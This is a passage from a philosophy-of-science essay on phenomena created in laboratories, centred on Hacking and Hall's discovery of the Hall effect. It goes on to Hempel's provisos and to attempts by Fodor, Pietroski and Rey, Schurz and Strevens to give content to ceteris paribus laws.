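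Lipton also doubted that much practical advice depends on whether fundamentalism or the patchwork view is right. Cartwright wants scientists to build shielded machines where they need control, and to rely on the methods of other sciences elsewhere. A fundamentalist can agree, because a physical model of a family's diet would be useless to a nutritionist even if one existed in principle. The patchwork view also does not imply that a machine is always worth building. Someone has to build it in the unshielded world, so some control must already be possible there, and the cost of construction is a reason against building it.

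## Effects that exist only in the laboratory

Some shielded arrangements produce effects that nobody had observed elsewhere. In *The creation of phenomena*, a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking used such cases to argue that scientists often create the phenomena that become "the centrepieces of theory". He was opposing the traditional picture, in which scientists discover phenomena in nature and then explain them. One of his examples was the Hall effect, a voltage that appears across a strip of metal when the strip carries a current through a magnetic field.

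### Hall's gold leaf

By 1879 Edwin Hall, a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, had read in James Clerk Maxwell's treatise on electricity that when a magnet pushes on a wire carrying a current, the force acts on the wire and not on the current. Hall found this odd, because a magnet generally has no effect on a wire without a current, and its force on a wire that carries one is proportional to the current. His teacher, Henry Rowland, also doubted Maxwell's statement and had already tried and failed to detect a force on the current itself.

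Hall first reasoned that if a magnet drew the current to one side of a wire, the wire's resistance should rise. In *On a New Action of the Magnet on Electric Currents* (1879), he described placing a flat spiral of wire between the poles of an electromagnet and taking 13 series of 40 readings, with the magnet on and off. The average change was a decrease of one part in five million, well below the one part in a million he could detect.

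Hall did not conclude that Maxwell was right. If electricity behaves like an incompressible fluid, a magnet might press the current towards one side of the wire without moving it. This would create a voltage between the two sides. Rowland had earlier looked for this voltage in a fairly thick metal plate, and he now suggested gold leaf mounted on glass. On 28 October Hall connected a galvanometer, which detects small currents, to opposite edges of the leaf. When he switched on the magnet, the needle moved and stayed in its new position. When he reversed the magnet, the needle moved the other way.

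A later derivation shows why the gold leaf mattered. Suppose a strip of width b and thickness t carries a current I at right angles to a magnetic field B. Each moving charge e, with average speed v, experiences a sideways force evB. Charge builds up at one edge until its electric field E pushes back equally hard, so E = vB. If n is the number of mobile charges per unit of volume, then I = nevbt, and the voltage across the strip is

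V = Eb = IB/(net).

A thinner strip gives a larger Hall voltage. Hall's strongest current and field, about 0.6 amperes and 0.2 teslas, produce about a tenth of a millivolt in gold leaf a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. In copper a quarter of a millimetre thick, they produce a voltage more than 3,000 times smaller. When Hall replaced the leaf with a thicker copper strip, his galvanometer showed no lasting effect. With the leaf, he varied the current and the field and found that the sideways current through the galvanometer was proportional to their product, to within about 8 per cent.

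Hacking held that the effect in its pure state, as a steady voltage that varies with the current and the field, exists only in certain kinds of apparatus. His claim allows that charge had already been pushed sideways, since magnets had acted on currents long before 1879 and by this formula there must have been tiny sideways voltages in Rowland's plates. Hall had similarly written that the new electromotive force "cannot, under ordinary conditions, manifest itself", because the circuit in which it might drive a current is incomplete. In a later review, Hacking (1990) credited Maxwell with the general idea that experimenters isolate their apparatus from "disturbing agents" and so create phenomena that do not occur in nature.

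Hacking did not think that experimenters create the things they experiment on. As Iseda points out in *Did Hacking Convert?*, he believed that physicists had created the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, but not the electrons.

### How ideas, apparatus and data come to fit

In *The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences* (1992), Hacking asked why so much laboratory knowledge lasts when experimenters can change almost every part of an experiment. He answered that they adjust the parts until the parts agree with one another, which produces "a curious tailor-made fit between our ideas, our apparatus, and our observations". A mature theory is then true of the phenomena that its own instruments produce and measure, and nobody compares it directly with the world outside.

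*Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), from the newsletter Measure for Measure, quotes Hacking's definition of a laboratory science as one that studies phenomena that rarely or never occur in a pure state until people bring them under surveillance. This excludes botany and palaeontology. His claim also concerns matter and energy, not people, who he argued elsewhere may change in response to being classified. It is limited to established science, because he thought research at the frontier could be unstable to any degree. Knorr Cetina (1999) similarly observed in *What Is a Laboratory?* that laboratory objects are usually extracts, traces or purified versions of what occurs in nature.

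Hacking listed fifteen elements that scientists can adjust, in three groups. Hall's experiment contains most of them:

| Group | Elements | Examples from Hall's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Questions, background knowledge, systematic theory, topical hypotheses, models of the apparatus | Maxwell's theory; the hypothesis that a magnet presses a current sideways |
| Things | Target, source of modification, detectors, tools, data generators | Gold leaf, electromagnet, galvanometer, glass plate |
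| Marks | Data, and their assessment, reduction, analysis and interpretation | Needle readings; the calculation that showed proportionality |

Topical hypotheses connect a general theory to a particular experiment. After his first failure, Hall replaced one such hypothesis, "the magnet moves the current", with "the magnet presses on the current". He then changed what he measured and, on Rowland's advice, the metal he measured it in.

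Hacking described a longer chain of adjustments in a lecture on very cold gases, *Another New World Is Being Constructed Right Now*. In the 1980s physicists learned to cool atoms with laser beams tuned slightly below the frequency that the atoms absorb most strongly. An atom moving towards a beam meets its light at a higher frequency, because of the Doppler effect, so it absorbs more of that light and slows down. The random kicks from light that the atom re-emits limit the cooling. According to the theory, the lowest temperature T satisfies

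k_B T = ħΓ/2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and Γ is the rate at which an excited atom emits light. For sodium, T is about 240 millionths of a degree above absolute zero.

Results from groups in Paris and Stanford fitted the theory well enough, but those from a group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States did not. To find the temperature, physicists switch off the trap that holds the atoms and observe how fast the cloud spreads. The NIST group noticed that their results depended on where they put the detector, because atoms this slow visibly fall. More careful measurements showed that the atoms were at about 40 millionths of a degree, far colder than the theory allowed. Claude Cohen-Tannoudji in Paris and others then worked out a second mechanism, called Sisyphus cooling. The laser light creates hills and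 valleys in the atom's energy. The atom loses speed as it climbs a hill, and near the top the light tends to switch it into a state in which it is back in a valley and has to climb again.

The group first had to adjust its model of the detector, and theorists then had to change their account of what the lasers do. Hacking heard this version from Paul Lett, a member of the NIST group, and said it does not appear in print in this form. If it is accurate, it supports Hacking in one respect, since two good laboratories stopped looking once their numbers agreed with the prediction. But nobody had arranged to get the NIST result.

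### Whether agreement is cheap

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had argued that a failed prediction never shows which of the assumptions behind it is wrong, so a physicist can save a favourite hypothesis by giving up another. Hacking added that experimenters can also adjust their apparatus and data. Because they have fifteen things to adjust, agreement between theory and experiment might show little more than that they kept trying.

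Physicists now use the Hall effect in flat strips to learn what carries the current in metals and semiconductors, as Mani (2017) notes in *Hall sign reversal in certain metamaterials*. They measure the Hall voltage V and use the Hall formula to calculate the carrier density n. Because any voltage yields some value of n, such a measurement cannot by itself contradict the formula.

The formula can be tested by counting the charges in another way. An atom of silver has one outer electron and an atom of zinc has two. If these electrons carry the current, the Hall coefficient, −1/(ne), should be about −10.7 for silver and −4.7 for zinc, in units of 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres per coulomb. *The Discovery of the Hall Effect* (Leadstone, 1979) lists the measured values as −8.4 and +3.3. The formula is wrong by about a quarter for silver, and it gives the wrong sign for zinc, which behaves as if positive charges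 carried the current. Hall reported a positive sign for iron, cobalt and (with a question mark) zinc in 1881. Nobody could explain such signs until the end of the 1920s, when physicists applied quantum mechanics to electrons in crystals. They found that when electrons nearly fill a range of energies, the few empty states behave like positive charges.

Hall's results also went against the theory preferred by his teacher, Rowland, who suspected a link between the new effect and the rotation of polarized light by a magnet. Rowland therefore expected iron to have the opposite sign to gold and silver. Iron did, but nickel, which is also strongly magnetic, had the same sign as gold. Others suggested that the magnet strained the fixed strip by pulling on it, and that this strain could generate heat and so a thermoelectric voltage. Hall fixed two similar strips of soft steel to glass in different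 ways, so that the strain would differ, and found that the strain made no significant difference. *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* (2026) lists testing background assumptions separately, as Hall did here, among the factors that affect how precise a science's tests can be.

In *Philosophy in the Laboratory*, a comment on an earlier, twelve-element version of Hacking's thesis, Galison (1988) gave a more general reason why agreement is hard to manufacture. In his view, science is stable because theorists, experimenters and instrument builders work in partly separate traditions, which do not all change at once. His example was high-temperature superconductivity, which experimenters had recently discovered, contrary to accepted theory. Galison's account explains the difficulty better than Hacking's does, because a theorist who wanted to change the meaning of a galvanometer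 reading to save a hypothesis would also have to satisfy everyone who uses galvanometers for something else.

Hacking had himself relied on agreement between independent instruments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he argued that dots in cells called dense bodies are real because ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes all show the same pattern. The entry concludes that this argument holds even if we need theories of light to know that the microscopes work differently.

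Hacking's most ambitious claim was that Newtonian mechanics is true to the measurements of one class of instruments and relativity to those of another. The orbit of Mercury is an awkward case for this claim, because the telescopes and clocks that showed it departing from Newton's theory were of the same kinds that had supported the theory elsewhere. Hacking could reply that astronomy is not clearly a laboratory science, since astronomers do not interfere with planets. But then his thesis would have little bearing on the law of gravitation, which is where the dispute over hedged laws began.

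### Local laws and isolated laws

An effect created in the laboratory could obey a law that holds only in the apparatus, or it could follow from a general law that the apparatus isolates. The formula V = IB/(net) applies to a flat strip in which the current cannot escape sideways, but the force evB used to derive it also acts outside such strips. About 100 kilometres above the polar regions, electrons drift at right angles to the electric and magnetic fields, while collisions with the air hold back the heavier ions. The resulting natural flow, called a Hall current, can reach a million amperes. Hall had hoped to design an apparatus in which the current would move sideways instead of only pressing toward one side.

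So the regularity holds only in the strip, but the force law also helps explain what happens elsewhere. A defender of the patchwork view can accept this, because physicists can model the upper atmosphere with the concepts of electromagnetism.

A better test is an effect that theorists predicted long before anyone could produce it. In 1925 Albert Einstein, building on work by Satyendra Nath Bose, calculated that at a low enough temperature many of the atoms in certain gases would fall into the same lowest-energy state. Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman produced this Bose–Einstein condensate in Boulder, Colorado, in June 1995, by cooling rubidium atoms to less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Even empty space is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so the condensate is a very strong case of a created phenomenon. About ten years later, Hacking estimated that more than 150 groups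 had made condensates.

Mutual adjustment cannot explain the success of Einstein's prediction, because for 70 years there was no apparatus to adjust it to. We would expect the success if quantum theory is general and the Boulder group isolated one of its consequences. Cartwright could reply that the physicists built their trap so that quantum theory could represent everything in it that mattered. Her view would then be consistent with the evidence, but the theory still had to hold in conditions far from any in which physicists had tested it in the 1920s. Its success there is better evidence for general laws than Hoefer's point that hydrogen behaves the same way in a living room.

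### Technology outside the laboratory

The most common objection to confining laws to laboratories is that devices developed there also work elsewhere. Mani lists magnetometers, position sensors and ignition-timing switches for engines among the uses of the Hall effect. In a typical ignition switch, a magnet or toothed wheel turns with a shaft, and the Hall voltage in a nearby chip changes as it passes. The chip works in a moving car, in rain and next to a hot engine. This would be surprising if physicists had only fitted their theory to their own apparatus.

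Hacking replied that we "remake little bits of our environment" until they reproduce what first happened in the laboratory. He called the result a quasi-laboratory, and thought its success was due to hard work, not a miracle. The ignition switch fits this description well. The manufacturer seals a thin piece of semiconductor in plastic and adds a circuit that supplies a steady current, and often another that corrects for changes in temperature. The car maker fixes the distance to the magnet. Cartwright had said something similar about aeroplanes.

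This reply can be tested because a manufacturer can state a chip's operating conditions in advance, for example a temperature between −40 and 150 degrees Celsius and a certain supply voltage, and anyone can check whether the chip fails outside them. It would be empty if people called a place a quasi-laboratory merely because the device worked there.

Hacking's reply explains why the chip behaves as it did in the laboratory, but it does not cover what the chip measures. Many phones contain a compass that uses Hall sensors to detect the earth's magnetic field. The manufacturer controls the sensor but not the earth's field, and the compass is useful only because that field acts on the charges in the chip as an electromagnet's field does. Medicines raise the same difficulty. A drug company can purify a tablet and control the dose, but it cannot reproduce laboratory conditions in every patient's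 body. "Measure for Measure", which raised the examples of drugs and vaccines, could not accept Hacking's answer wholesale, although it asked how much laboratory science fails to solve practical problems for the reason he gave.

Technology that works outside the laboratory is good evidence that some laws hold beyond the arrangements in which physicists established them. It is weaker evidence that they hold everywhere, since engineers choose where to use a device and abandon designs that fail.

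In her later work, Cartwright turns from whether laws are true to what makes science reliable. In *Theory + Experiment Do Not a Science Make*, she attributed the achievements of science to a "dense interwoven net" of theories, measures, models, methods and data that constrain and support one another. Cartwright, Jeremy Hardie, Eleonora Montuschi, Matthew Soleiman and Ann Thresher (2022) developed the idea in *The Tangle of Science*, where a scientific product is reliable if we can count on it to do what it is meant to do. The net resembles Hacking's fit between elements, but it includes work on very different topics. Reliability is also a different standard from stability, since a laboratory science can be stable for a century without producing anything that works in a factory.

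They also argue, according to Patton's 2024 review of the book, that equating truth with practical success is too hasty. A claim may be true even if its consequences for a practical situation are hard to work out and it is not the best one to rely on there. A fundamentalist can agree with this, so the book does not settle whether the laws of physics are universal. It does explain why engineers need more than a law. A car maker cannot use the formula for the Hall voltage to work out whether the plastic around the chip will crack after ten years beside an engine.

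## Hempel's provisos: the unstated premise in predictions

Almost every prediction from a scientific theory rests on what Carl Hempel called a proviso. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, defined it as the assumption that nothing affects the outcome in a particular case except the factors the prediction already includes. For example, a car maker who relies on a sensor assumes that nothing beyond the conditions on the data sheet will affect it. Provisos were awkward for Hempel's own covering-law model, which treats a prediction as a deduction from laws and circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* mentions the paper as an example of his willingness to reconsider earlier positions.

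### The thread and the magnet

Canfield and Lehrer (1961), in *A Note on Prediction and Deduction*, had already attacked the idea that predictions are deductions. Their example, with numbers added here, involves a thread that breaks under any pull above 10 newtons. If a 1.5 kg iron weight hangs from it, gravity pulls the weight down with 14.7 newtons, so the thread should break. But if a magnet above the weight pulls it up with 6 newtons, the thread carries only 8.7 newtons and holds.

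No law can list everything that might keep a weight from falling, so if predictions were deductions, nobody could make any. Scientists do make predictions, so Canfield and Lehrer concluded that the deductive account is wrong. As Coffa noted in *Deductive predictions* (1968), the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller went further and suggested that most covering-law explanations might be inductive arguments.

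A physicist could reply that the proper law concerns the tension in the thread, which breaks if the tension exceeds 10 newtons. This covers the magnet, a hand under the weight and anything else that takes part of the load. But to predict the result from the weight, the physicist then also has to assume that only gravity and the thread act on it. The law is now complete, but that assumption may be false in a particular case.

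### Hempel's broken magnet

Hempel distinguished the terms that a theory introduces from those that scientists already understood without it. In an elementary theory of magnetism, "magnet" and "north pole" are theoretical terms, while "metal bar" and "iron filings" are familiar ones. His example of a prediction has four stages:

1. Iron filings are clinging to a metal bar.
2. The bar is a magnet.
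3. If someone breaks the bar in two, both pieces are magnets, and their poles attract or repel each other.
4. If someone hangs the pieces close together on long thin threads, at the same height, they will turn until they lie in a straight line.

The prediction begins and ends in familiar terms but uses theoretical ones in between. None of its steps is a valid deduction, even with the whole theory of magnetism as a premise. Iron filings clinging to the bar do not prove that it is a magnet, since it might be lead with glue on it. Hempel set this difficulty aside as a case of the general problem of induction. The other two steps need provisos. Breaking the bar at a high temperature may demagnetize the pieces. A strong external magnetic field would make the hanging pieces settle parallel to each other instead of in line, and a draught could also keep them from lining up.

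The earth's magnetic field can be enough to upset the prediction. If each piece has a magnetic moment of 1 ampere-square-metre, which is typical of a small bar magnet, then at 10 centimetres the field each exerts on the other is about ten times as strong as the horizontal part of the earth's field in northern Europe. At half a metre the earth's field is more than ten times as strong as theirs, and both pieces point north.

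Hempel objected to replacing the proviso with a probability. Rudolf Carnap had suggested in 1956 that theoretical terms have only probabilistic links to observations. Hempel answered that the theory of magnetism contains no figure for how often draughts or stray fields interfere, and he doubted that any scientific theory contains such figures.

The remaining option is to add the proviso as a premise. If T is the theory, S₁ the description of the initial state, P the proviso and S₂ the prediction, the inference becomes

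T, S₁, P; therefore S₂.

This is valid, but Hempel pointed out that we usually can't state P in familiar terms, because it has to exclude things like other magnetic fields. He saw this as a problem for instrumentalists, who regard a theory as a device for turning observations into predictions of other observations. To know when to use the device, they would have to check conditions that only theoretical terms can describe.

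The proviso P does not follow from the theory either, because nothing in the law of gravitation excludes other forces. Given the masses of two stars and the distance between them, an astronomer can deduce their gravitational attraction without any proviso, but to deduce their accelerations she has to assume that no other force acts on them. Hempel at first wondered whether the language of mechanics could express this assumption, which has to exclude friction, radiation pressure and "any telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". He then saw that it could, because force in Newton's second law means total force. The proviso is then that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. An astronomer who applies this to real stars still has to assume that she has counted every influence on them.

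A proviso requires the list of factors to be complete in fact, so it differs from the rule that one should use all the available evidence. Someone who follows that rule may still be relying on a false proviso.

### Neptune and Mercury

A prediction of a planet's path from Newton's theory assumes that the list of bodies acting on the planet is complete. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that the list was incomplete. In September 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position he had worked out. Even at its closest, Neptune pulls on Uranus only about one six-thousandth as hard as the sun does.

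Le Verrier tried the same remedy for Mercury, whose ellipse turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than the 532 that the known planets explain, but nobody ever found his planet Vulcan. In 1915 Einstein explained the remainder with general relativity, on which the ellipse turns by an extra angle of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

in each orbit, where M is the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the ellipse and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 seconds of arc. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43. For Uranus the proviso had been false, and for Mercury the theory was.

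When a prediction fails, logic shows only that T, S₁ and P are not all true. Imre Lakatos made this a difficulty for Karl Popper's view that scientists test theories by trying to refute them. In a 1970 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that some theories forbid an event only if no other factor influences it. According to Keil's *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, Lakatos thought such clauses were the norm in science. The difficulty resembles Duhem's, but Hempel considered his own conclusion stronger. He held that even a comprehensive system of hypotheses normally implies no observation, because the deduction still needs a proviso about the particular case.

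Lakatos proposed testing the clause separately, by naming particular factors that might be at work and looking for each. Suppose, with invented figures, that an astronomer is 99 per cent sure of a theory and 90 per cent sure that she has listed every relevant body. Suppose also that the theory's truth and the list's completeness are independent, and that a prediction fails whenever either the theory or the list is wrong. After a failure, the chance that the list is incomplete rises to 92 per cent, while the chance that the theory is false is only 9 per cent, so she should look for another planet. If her searches had already cut the chance of an unlisted body to 0.1 per cent, the same failure would make it 91 per cent likely that the theory is false.

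Scientists sometimes blame a disturbing factor that they cannot identify. When Millikan used oil drops to argue that electric charge comes in multiples of a smallest unit, Felix Ehrenhaft reported charges well below that unit. Millikan replied that dust might have settled on the drops, some drops might have partly evaporated, or the battery might have weakened. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such factors and still got deviant results. Nobody has fully explained these results, but other laboratories could not generally reproduce them, and Millikan's value for the unit held up in different applications. Millikan had also left deviant measurements of his own unpublished, sometimes without even guessing at the cause.

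Hempel thought that if scientists did this as a general policy, their theories would lose all predictive force. He suggested that in ordinary periods they look only for disturbing factors that some accepted theory recognises. An astronomer whose planet departs from its predicted orbit considers gravity, magnetism and friction but not telekinesis, because no accepted theory describes when telekinesis would act or how to screen it out. This rule helped astronomers explain the orbit of Uranus but not that of Mercury, which required a new theory of gravity.

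### Whether the proviso belongs to the law

Many philosophers took Hempel to have shown that even the laws of physics need a hedge. Fodor, for instance, wrote in 1991 that Hempel's considerations made it plausible that there are no strict laws of nature. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, replied that this confuses two kinds of condition. A hedge is a qualification without which the law would be false, while Hempel's provisos are conditions for applying a law that is meant to be true without qualification. In the example of the stars, F = ma and the law of gravitation need no added clause. The proviso is a claim about those two stars, so if it is false, the astronomer is mistaken about the stars and the laws still have no exception.

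Hempel's text supports them, since he wrote that a proviso concerns a particular application and is not a clause to attach to the theory as a whole. Keil reaches a similar view from the meaning of "ceteris paribus". He thinks the phrase belongs in statements about single cases, not in general laws, because which "other things" it refers to depends on the occasion.

This reply does not establish that any strict law is true. Earman and Roberts claimed only that there would be strict laws if typical theories of fundamental physics were true. Their example was Einstein's equation relating the curvature of space-time to matter and energy. Cartwright could accept the distinction and still deny that F = ma holds where a cause other than a force acts, but she would need her own arguments, because Hempel's do not support that denial.

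Earman and Roberts thought that Hempel's insight explains why other sciences lack strict laws. Biologists and economists describe things that people can observe without any theory of fundamental physics. If such a theory implies regularities among those things only when someone adds a proviso in the terms of physics, then the laws of physics do not guarantee any generalization that can be stated in the terms of biology or economics. Earman and Roberts borrowed an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, the generalization that a person who wants something will take steps to get it. Many physical conditions could defeat it, and most of them correspond to nothing a psychologist would describe as a belief or desire. Their argument assumes that a law of economics or psychology would have to follow from physics, an assumption they admitted one might reject.

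Eliot (2011), in *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, objected that the problems of provisos and of hedged laws are too closely related to separate in this way. But he agreed that Hempel's discussion differs from the usual worry about hedged laws, because it becomes entangled with scepticism. Nobody can prove that no angel is pushing a star, but that is a doubt about what we can know rather than about what the law of gravitation means.

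### Lange's reading

Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, read Hempel's paper as posing the dilemma that a law is false without its hedge and empty with it. Earman and Roberts pointed out that this is not the problem Hempel posed, but Lange's answer still bears on how scientists use provisos that they never state. A physicist who predicts how much a heated bar will lengthen does not mention that nobody is hammering on its end, because everyone who might question the prediction already knows this. For Lange, the phrase "in the absence of disturbing factors" gets its content from this shared understanding. He thought every rule depends on such understanding, since any instruction for applying a rule would itself need to be applied. Hempel similarly ended by comparing the judgement of provisos to the choice between theories, which scientists learn more through training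 than from explicit rules.

A steel bar one metre long expands by about 0.12 millimetres when its temperature rises by 10 degrees. If light hammering shortens it by a thousandth of a millimetre, a builder can ignore the hammering but a maker of precision gauges cannot. Whether a factor counts as disturbing therefore depends partly on the purpose of the prediction, although the bar's actual length does not. From this Lange drew the radical conclusion that the law of thermal expansion is a norm about which facts justify which predictions, not a description of a regularity in the lengths of bars.

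Earman and Roberts found it counterintuitive to treat laws as rules of inference. They also worried that unspoken agreement might not keep scientists honest, since a whole community could quietly change what it counts as interference whenever a result is inconvenient. They wanted the content of a law fixed before anyone tests it. Lange later replied that even a fully explicit technical term gets its meaning from shared background understanding, so spelling out the hedge would not remove the dependence on that understanding. This is a fair point about meaning, but it does not answer the worry about honesty. An explicit condition, such as that no external stress acts on the bar, at least gives critics a stated standard to hold scientists to.

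### Relying on a prediction

Whether the condition belongs to the law or to its application makes little practical difference to someone who has to act on a prediction. If a magnet is holding up the weight, the thread will not break either way. Earman and Roberts themselves noted that an astronomer who treats the earth and the sun as the only two bodies still has to ask how far to trust the resulting predictions. The same question applies to the environment assumptions in proofs that a machine is safe, which are the conditions a proof takes for granted about the machine's surroundings.

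The chance that a prediction comes true is at least as high as the chance that the theory, the initial description and the proviso are all true. It may be higher, because a disturbing factor can be too small to matter. But the theory doesn't give a probability for the proviso, so the user has to estimate one from experience with similar cases. The estimate matters most for predictions that people use repeatedly. If a proviso has a 99 per cent chance of holding on each of 100 independent occasions, the chance that it holds on all of them is about 37 per cent.

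Shielding and monitoring can raise these chances, but engineers shield against the factors they know about. The Gravity Probe B team did not foresee the voltage patches, but noticed their effect on the gyroscopes while there was still time to measure it. An engineer who hangs a load from a single cable may get no such warning.

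## The charge that hedged laws are empty, and attempts to fill in the hedge

An explicit condition gives critics a standard, but many hedged laws come with only a blanket one, such as "unless something interferes". Lange's dilemma, that such a law is false without its hedge and empty with it, is the main objection to them. Consider the law that the price of a good rises when demand rises and supply stays constant. Let A(x) mean that x is a market in which this happens to demand and supply, and let B(x) mean that the price in x rises. Without a hedge, the law is

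for all x: if A(x), then B(x).

One market where an earthquake or a wave of irrational behaviour keeps the price down makes this false. Since economists could never finish a list of such exceptions, they may add "unless something interferes", and the law becomes

for all x: if A(x), then B(x) or something prevents B(x).

A law of the form "if A(x), then B(x), unless something prevents B(x)" makes a real claim only if we can tell what counts as preventing B without checking whether B happened. If anything present when B fails to occur counts as preventing it, the law reduces to "if A(x), then B(x) or not B(x)", which is true whatever happens.

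Lange compared this to a runner who says she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she mentions a new exception, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March." Her listeners soon realize that no result would make her withdraw the claim, so she has not claimed anything.

Some open-ended qualifiers are not empty in this way. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange gives the example that no one but an aristocrat was a commissioned officer in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, had committed fraud, or had shown exceptional gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". The listed items show what kind of exception to expect, and having red hair would not count. Even Earman and colleagues, who reject hedged laws, accept that this statement is perfectly meaningful. A defender of hedged laws must therefore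 explain how scientists' hedges differ from the runner's excuses.

### Fodor's completers

Jerry Fodor's explanation was that the missing condition exists even if the science that uses the law has no words for it. Psychologists cannot list everything that might stop a thirsty person from drinking, but neurologists or physicists might be able to. Fodor called the missing condition a completer. Many different states of the brain can amount to thirst, and he called each of them a realizer of thirst. In his 1991 definition, a condition C completes a realizer R of A, for the result B, if

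1. R and C together are strictly sufficient for B;
2. R alone is not sufficient for B;
3. C alone is not sufficient for B.

For "other things being equal, thirsty people drink", R might be a pattern of brain activity, and C would then include water within reach, working nerves and no stronger wish to do something else. The simplest proposal is that the hedged law is true if every realizer of A has a completer. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that a mental state can have such varied realizers that some of them probably have no completer. Severe brain damage, for example, might leave someone in a state that still counts as thirst but would not lead to drinking under any conditions.

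Fodor accepted the objection and weakened the requirement. On his revised account, "other things being equal, A leads to B" is true if every realizer of A meets at least one of two conditions:

1. it has a completer for B;
2. it has completers for many other laws about A.

The second condition lets in bad laws. In 1992 Peter Mott gave the counterexample "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt". Presumably few if any realizers of thirst have a completer for eating salt, but they have completers for plenty of genuine laws about thirst, such as the one about drinking. Each realizer therefore meets the second condition, and the law about salt counts as true. Arnold Silverberg proposed also requiring that sufficiently many realizers of A have completers for B itself. Earman and Roberts thought this blocked Mott's example, although they shared Silverberg's worry that "sufficiently many"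 is as vague as "other things being equal".

The repair fails because completers are easy to find. Suppose someone offers a large reward to any thirsty person who eats a spoonful of salt. For people who want the money and can swallow the salt, thirst and the offer together lead to eating salt, but neither does so alone. The offer is then part of a completer for ordinary thirst, so the law about salt is true again.

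James Woodward made a similar objection with an example from physics. Fodor's account makes it a law that, other things being equal, charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared, for any n. Let n be 5. An electron accelerates at that rate in an electric field of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ volts per metre if no other force acts on it. Being an electron is not enough, because it would not accelerate without the field, and the field is not enough, because it would not accelerate a neutral particle. The field and the absence of other forces therefore complete the law for electrons, and a field of about 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ volts per metre does the same for protons. A different pair of fields completes the law for 6 metres per second squared, so Fodor's account makes both laws true.

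The economist and philosopher Daniel Hausman thought that the context of an inquiry selects the completer. When economists say that demand for a good rises as its price falls, they assume that tastes and the prices of other goods stay the same. Selecting the completer by context would exclude odd ones, such as the offer of money for eating salt. But Earman and Roberts doubted that any condition stated in economic terms would make the law strict, and they found it even less plausible that an economic context could pick out the physical conditions that would do so. Keil objects more generally that it is much easier to require that a completer exist than to specify one. Until someone specifies it, we know no better than before when to expect B.

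### Pietroski and Rey's independent explanations

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey avoided the need for a completer known in advance. In 1995 they compared a hedged law to a cheque. Whoever asserts the law promises that, if an A turns up without B, some factor other than the law's failure will explain why. If nobody can find one, the cheque was no good. In simplified form, "other things being equal, As are Bs" is true and not empty if

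1. A and B are the kind of properties that can appear in laws;
2. whenever an A is not a B, an independent factor explains why;
3. in at least one case, either the law helps to explain why an A is a B, or such a factor explains why an A is not.

A factor is independent if it also explains something other than the missing B that neither follows logically from the missing B nor depends on it causally. For example, a magnet that stops a loaded thread from breaking also attracts any iron filings nearby. The runner could meet the second condition if she blamed a muddy track that had slowed everyone else too, but "except on sunny Tuesdays" explains nothing apart from her own failure.

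Earman and Roberts showed that the three conditions also allow laws in which A has nothing to do with B. Their example was "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity". A copper ball conducts, and although a glass marble does not, its molecular structure explains why and also explains other facts about the glass, such as some of its thermal properties. The same is true of any other sphere that does not conduct, so the law meets all three conditions. So does the opposite law, that spherical bodies do not conduct, because the structure of copper explains why the copper ball is an exception.

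Replacing "spherical" with a more respectable property does not help. Earman and colleagues used the example that white substances are safe to eat. Whenever a white substance is dangerous, there is presumably an independent chemical explanation. Anticipating the objection that whiteness is not a fit property for a law, they pointed out that "compounds containing hydrogen" works just as well. Water and sugar contain hydrogen, but so does hydrogen cyanide, and chemists can explain why it is poisonous.

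Gerhard Schurz's example, that whoever looks to the right sees a kangaroo, is a problem for Pietroski and Rey as well as for Fodor. Looking to the right is enough for seeing a kangaroo if one is standing there in plain view, so the kangaroo is a completer. When someone looks to the right and sees no kangaroo, that is because none is there. This fact is independent because it also explains why a camera pointing the same way does not photograph one.

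Schurz also proved in 2001 why such examples are so easy to construct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that a hedged law that satisfies Pietroski and Rey's conditions amounts to the following claim. For every individual d that is an A, there is some condition C, true of d, such that one of these is a strict law:

all As that are C are Bs, or

all As that are C are not Bs.

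In other words, something always determines whether an A is a B. This is not quite empty, because it would be false if chance decided the matter. But it is a claim about determinism, and it implies nothing about whether being an A makes any difference to being a B. If the conductivity of every body has an identifiable cause, the law about spheres meets this condition, and so does a law about bodies bought in March.

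Schurz concluded that the conditions are too weak, because they don't require any connection between A and B, and also too strong, because they exclude laws in areas where chance plays a part. For example, if chance partly decides which smokers develop cancer, nothing may explain why a particular smoker stayed healthy, and "other things being equal, smokers develop cancer" fails the second condition. The criticism that the conditions are too strong works only if they are necessary for a hedged law. Earman and Roberts describe them as merely sufficient, so a law that fails them might still be true for some other reason, but the spheres are a counterexample on either reading.

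The obvious repair is to require that A be relevant to B. Earman and Roberts replied that we might be able to understand this kind of relevance only through the notion of a law, which would make the definition circular. They thought leaving relevance undefined was no better.

### Strevens's target mechanism

Strevens builds the missing connection into the meaning of a hedged law. He applies this only to causal generalizations, which scientists use to describe the effects of a particular mechanism, and he assumes that the mechanism is deterministic. He calls it the target mechanism. On his account, "other things being equal, Fs are G" means that

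when conditions O hold, being F brings about G by way of the target mechanism M.

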